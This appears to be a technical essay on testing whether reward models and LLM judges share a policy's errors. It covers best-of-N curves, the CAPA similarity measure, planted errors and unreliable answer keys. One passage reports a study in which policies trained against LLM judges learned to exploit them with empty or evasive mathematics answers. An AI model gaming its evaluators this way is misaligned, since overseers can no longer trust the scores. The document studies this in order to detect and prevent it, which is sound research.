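Best-of-N offers a test with no training and no formula for the optimal policy. Draw a large pool of M answers to each prompt, and rank them by the reward model's score. If N answers come from this pool at random, the answer ranked i is the highest-scoring of them with probability

C(M − i, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each answer's true reward by this probability and adding up the results gives the expected quality for that N, so one pool is enough for the whole curve.

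The best-of-N accuracy curve should be plotted alongside the accuracy of a majority vote among N answers and the share of prompts on which at least one of N answers is right. A reward model that only favours frequent answers can score well above the accuracy of a single answer, but it will not beat the majority vote. The difference is clearer when prompts on which the policy's most frequent answer is wrong are plotted separately. On these prompts, accuracy falls as N grows if the reward model shares the policy's errors, and rises if it has complementary knowledge.

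Li, Fan and colleagues show why a reward model should be compared with a majority vote among the policy's answers. On two tests of questions about images, where agreement among the answers was a good sign of correctness, the vote beat their reward model by 1.4 to 3.8 points. In a setting where the majority was wrong on 32% of prompts, two of their reward models beat the vote by 10.8 and 7.2 points, and the one with the lower benchmark score did better. An untrained judge also beat the vote, by 9.2 points, so the advantage did not depend on the reward models' training.

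A good best-of-N curve does not guarantee good reinforcement learning, as Malik and colleagues found with their Llama-based reward models. One limitation is that selection can move the policy only so far. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the base policy is about log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Reaching 20 nats would take over a billion answers per prompt, so the test cannot reveal errors that a policy reaches only after long training.

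### Measure how far the errors overlap

Another approach compares the mistakes of the two models directly. Simple agreement is misleading here, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). For multiple-choice questions, let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that the two models give to option o. The observed agreement is

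c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

where the sum runs over the options. Now let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and k the number of options. If the models were independent and spread their errors evenly, they would agree with probability

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

and the similarity is

κ = ( c_obs − c_exp ) / ( 1 − c_exp )

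A CAPA score (κ) of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means as much agreement as independent models would have, and a negative score means less. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.28, and if they agree on 90%, it is 0.71. Unlike CAPA, an older measure called error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

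Goel and colleagues tested whether language models favour similar models when judging answers. Nine models judged free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without reference answers. On average, a judge's approval of a model correlated at 0.84 with the similarity between the two. Much of this reflected accuracy, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

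They also repeated the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Students gained more from the labels when they were less similar to the labeller, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between labeller and student.

Part of the gain seems to come from knowledge that only the labeller had. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the labeller got right but the student got wrong even after training on correct labels. When trained on the labeller's answers instead, the student got 42% of these questions right. Some may be borderline questions, on which any second training run would change the student's answer, so 42% probably overstates how much knowledge the labeller passed on.

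CAPA can be applied to a reward model by treating its highest-scoring option as its answer, with a probability of 1. The resulting similarity score, κ, needs to be read together with the reward model's accuracy, because a scorer that chooses at random has a κ of about 0 with any policy. Low similarity shows only that the errors differ, not that the reward model is right where the policy is wrong. The evidence is also correlational and relies on multiple-choice questions to measure similarity. Nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

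### Change the reward model's lineage

One can also test for shared errors, without any policy training, by building a reward model on each of two policies, P and Q, that had different pretraining. Both reward models should learn from the same comparisons. For each policy, one collects the questions on which its top answer is wrong and measures how often each reward model ranks the right answer above that wrong one.

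Suppose that on P's errors, the reward model built on P succeeds 35% of the time and the one built on Q succeeds 55% of the time. On Q's errors, the one built on P succeeds 50% of the time and the one built on Q 40%. The average success rate is then 52.5% for unrelated pairs and 37.5% for related ones, so being related lowers the success rate by 15 points. If one reward model is better overall, or one policy's errors are easier to spot, both averages rise equally and the difference stays the same.

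Lu and colleagues made a broader comparison without this control, in which 21 models from four families judged one another's answers on nine datasets. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from judges in the same family, and most from judges in other families. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from models in other families.

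The size of the family effect is uncertain because a strong model checking itself has few errors left to remove, whereas the average across families includes weaker solvers with more room to improve. Strong models may also have checked their work already. Lu and colleagues found signs of self-checking in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2% from older Llama and Qwen models.

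If a test found no difference between related and unrelated reward models, both lineages could still have the same misconceptions. Given Malik and colleagues' PPO results, a reward model that shares fewer of the policy's errors would not necessarily produce a better policy.

### Plant known errors

The tests above look for errors that nobody planted, so it is hard to know what they miss. An experimenter can instead deliberately teach the policy, the reward model or both a mistake. The mistake could be about the capital of an invented country, since pretraining contains nothing about it. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the policy names the right capital 90% of the time without the planted error and 30% of the time with it, and that the reward model scores either the right or the wrong city two points higher. If the policy chooses only between these two cities, the optimal policy at λ = 1 is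 as follows.

| Where the error is | Right answers before training | Right answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 90% | 99% |
| Policy only | 30% | 76% |
| Reward model only | 90% | 55% |
| Both models | 30% | 5% |

If real training departs from this pattern, effects between prompts or the training method must matter. Experimenters can also use the same four cases to check the other tests. If the ranking test misses an error that they planted in both models, its failure to detect natural errors is only weak evidence that there are none.

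Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used planting to study reward hacking. They fine-tuned a small policy to produce 14 kinds of empty or evasive answers to mathematics problems at controlled rates, then trained it with language models as judges. Before training, they calculated the exposure of each kind of answer:

exposure = how often the policy gives it × how often the judge accepts it

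In all 12 main runs where the policy came to exploit the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the kind exploited first in 6 of these runs, and the policy's initial frequency alone did so in 2.

A judge's overall accuracy was a misleading guide to whether it would be exploited. One judge with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% was exploited on hard problems in all three runs, while the model it was built from, at 93.3%, was exploited in only one. No judge was exploited on easy problems, where correct answers were common enough that a trick the judge accepted gained little advantage.

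These results depend on how much the researchers planted. The 14 kinds of planted answers replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, while the original policy gave such answers only 19 times in 174,760. Runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two kinds, which made up 3 to 3.8% of the examples. In all six runs, exposure predicted which kind the policy exploited first. It did not predict what happened later, when the policy sometimes switched to an answer that the judge accepted more often.

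For factual errors, it makes sense to plant mistakes that follow a rule, such as always naming a country's largest city as its capital, because training is more likely to amplify such mistakes than isolated ones. But a mistake planted by brief fine-tuning may be less ingrained than one learned in pretraining, and so easier to correct. Success on planted errors is therefore only weak evidence that a reward model will correct natural ones.

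### When there are no trusted labels

Most of these tests require knowing which answers are right. Even without knowing that, one can use the disagreement between two judges to put a minimum on their combined error. If they disagree on a fraction d of the questions, at least one of them is wrong on each of those, so their error rates add up to at least d. If they disagree on 30%, one of them must be wrong on at least 15% of all questions.

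*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to judges with more than two verdicts. The method goes through every possible number of right answers of each type and calculates whether all the judges could meet a required accuracy. If they could not in any of these cases, at least one judge must fall short. In an example with 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, GPT-4 and a panel of people could not both have been at least 50% accurate on every type of verdict. The method gives no false alarms, but it does not identify which judge falls short, and it cannot detect a mistake that all of them make.

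Measuring how often a reward model agrees with the policy doesn't reveal the errors they share. In the invented example, reward model X disagrees with the policy's favourite on 76 of 1,000 questions. These include 60 rescues, where X corrects the policy, and 16 regressions, where X replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Agreement alone can't distinguish the 140 shared errors from the 784 questions on which both are right. Someone who ranked reward models by agreement with the policy would prefer X to Y, which disagrees on 160 questions.

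Adding more judges does not remove the problem, since whole panels of models sometimes agree on a wrong answer. The evidence has to come from outside the models, such as the result of running the code, a measurement, a primary source or an expert with time to check.

Outside checks on disagreements alone would separate X's rescues from its regressions but would never find a shared error. Checking 100 randomly chosen agreements would find about 15 shared errors, because 140 of the 924 agreements are wrong. If only 1% were wrong, a 95% chance of finding at least one would require about 300 checks.

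### When the trusted labels are wrong

Outside evidence has errors too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions by experts in each area. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with access to tools and the internet, solved 49 of them. The researchers first thought it had failed on several of the 49, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions and concluded that Astra's answers were right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading has also exposed faulty evaluations in established physics benchmarks.

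The ranking test is especially sensitive to mistakes in the answer key, because it keeps only the questions on which the policy's favourite disagrees with the key. These mistakes distort the result more as the policy improves. Suppose 2% of the key's answers are wrong. If the policy's favourite is right on 95% of 1,000 questions, the key marks about 69 favourites as wrong, of which 19 are actually right. At 99% accuracy, it marks about 30 as wrong, of which 20 are right. On those questions, a reward model that correctly supports the policy is counted as sharing its errors, while one that prefers the key's wrong answer is counted as correcting them.

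Developers can recheck every question on which the policy and the answer key disagree, but this misses mistakes that both make. Such shared mistakes are more likely when the key is not independent of the models. Some of the experts in TheoPhysEval used AI tools to help solve their own problems. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues labelled an answer as accurate or inaccurate when two language models agreed, and checked only some of the labels by hand. If both models made the same error, a wrong answer could therefore be labelled accurate, and a reward model that shared the error would be wrongly credited with knowledge.

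Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating the answer key as one more test taker that may be wrong. When the key and the judges disagree, both need to be checked. A test for shared errors should therefore take a random sample of the questions on which the policy, the reward model and the key all agree, and recheck them against a source that none of the three relied on.
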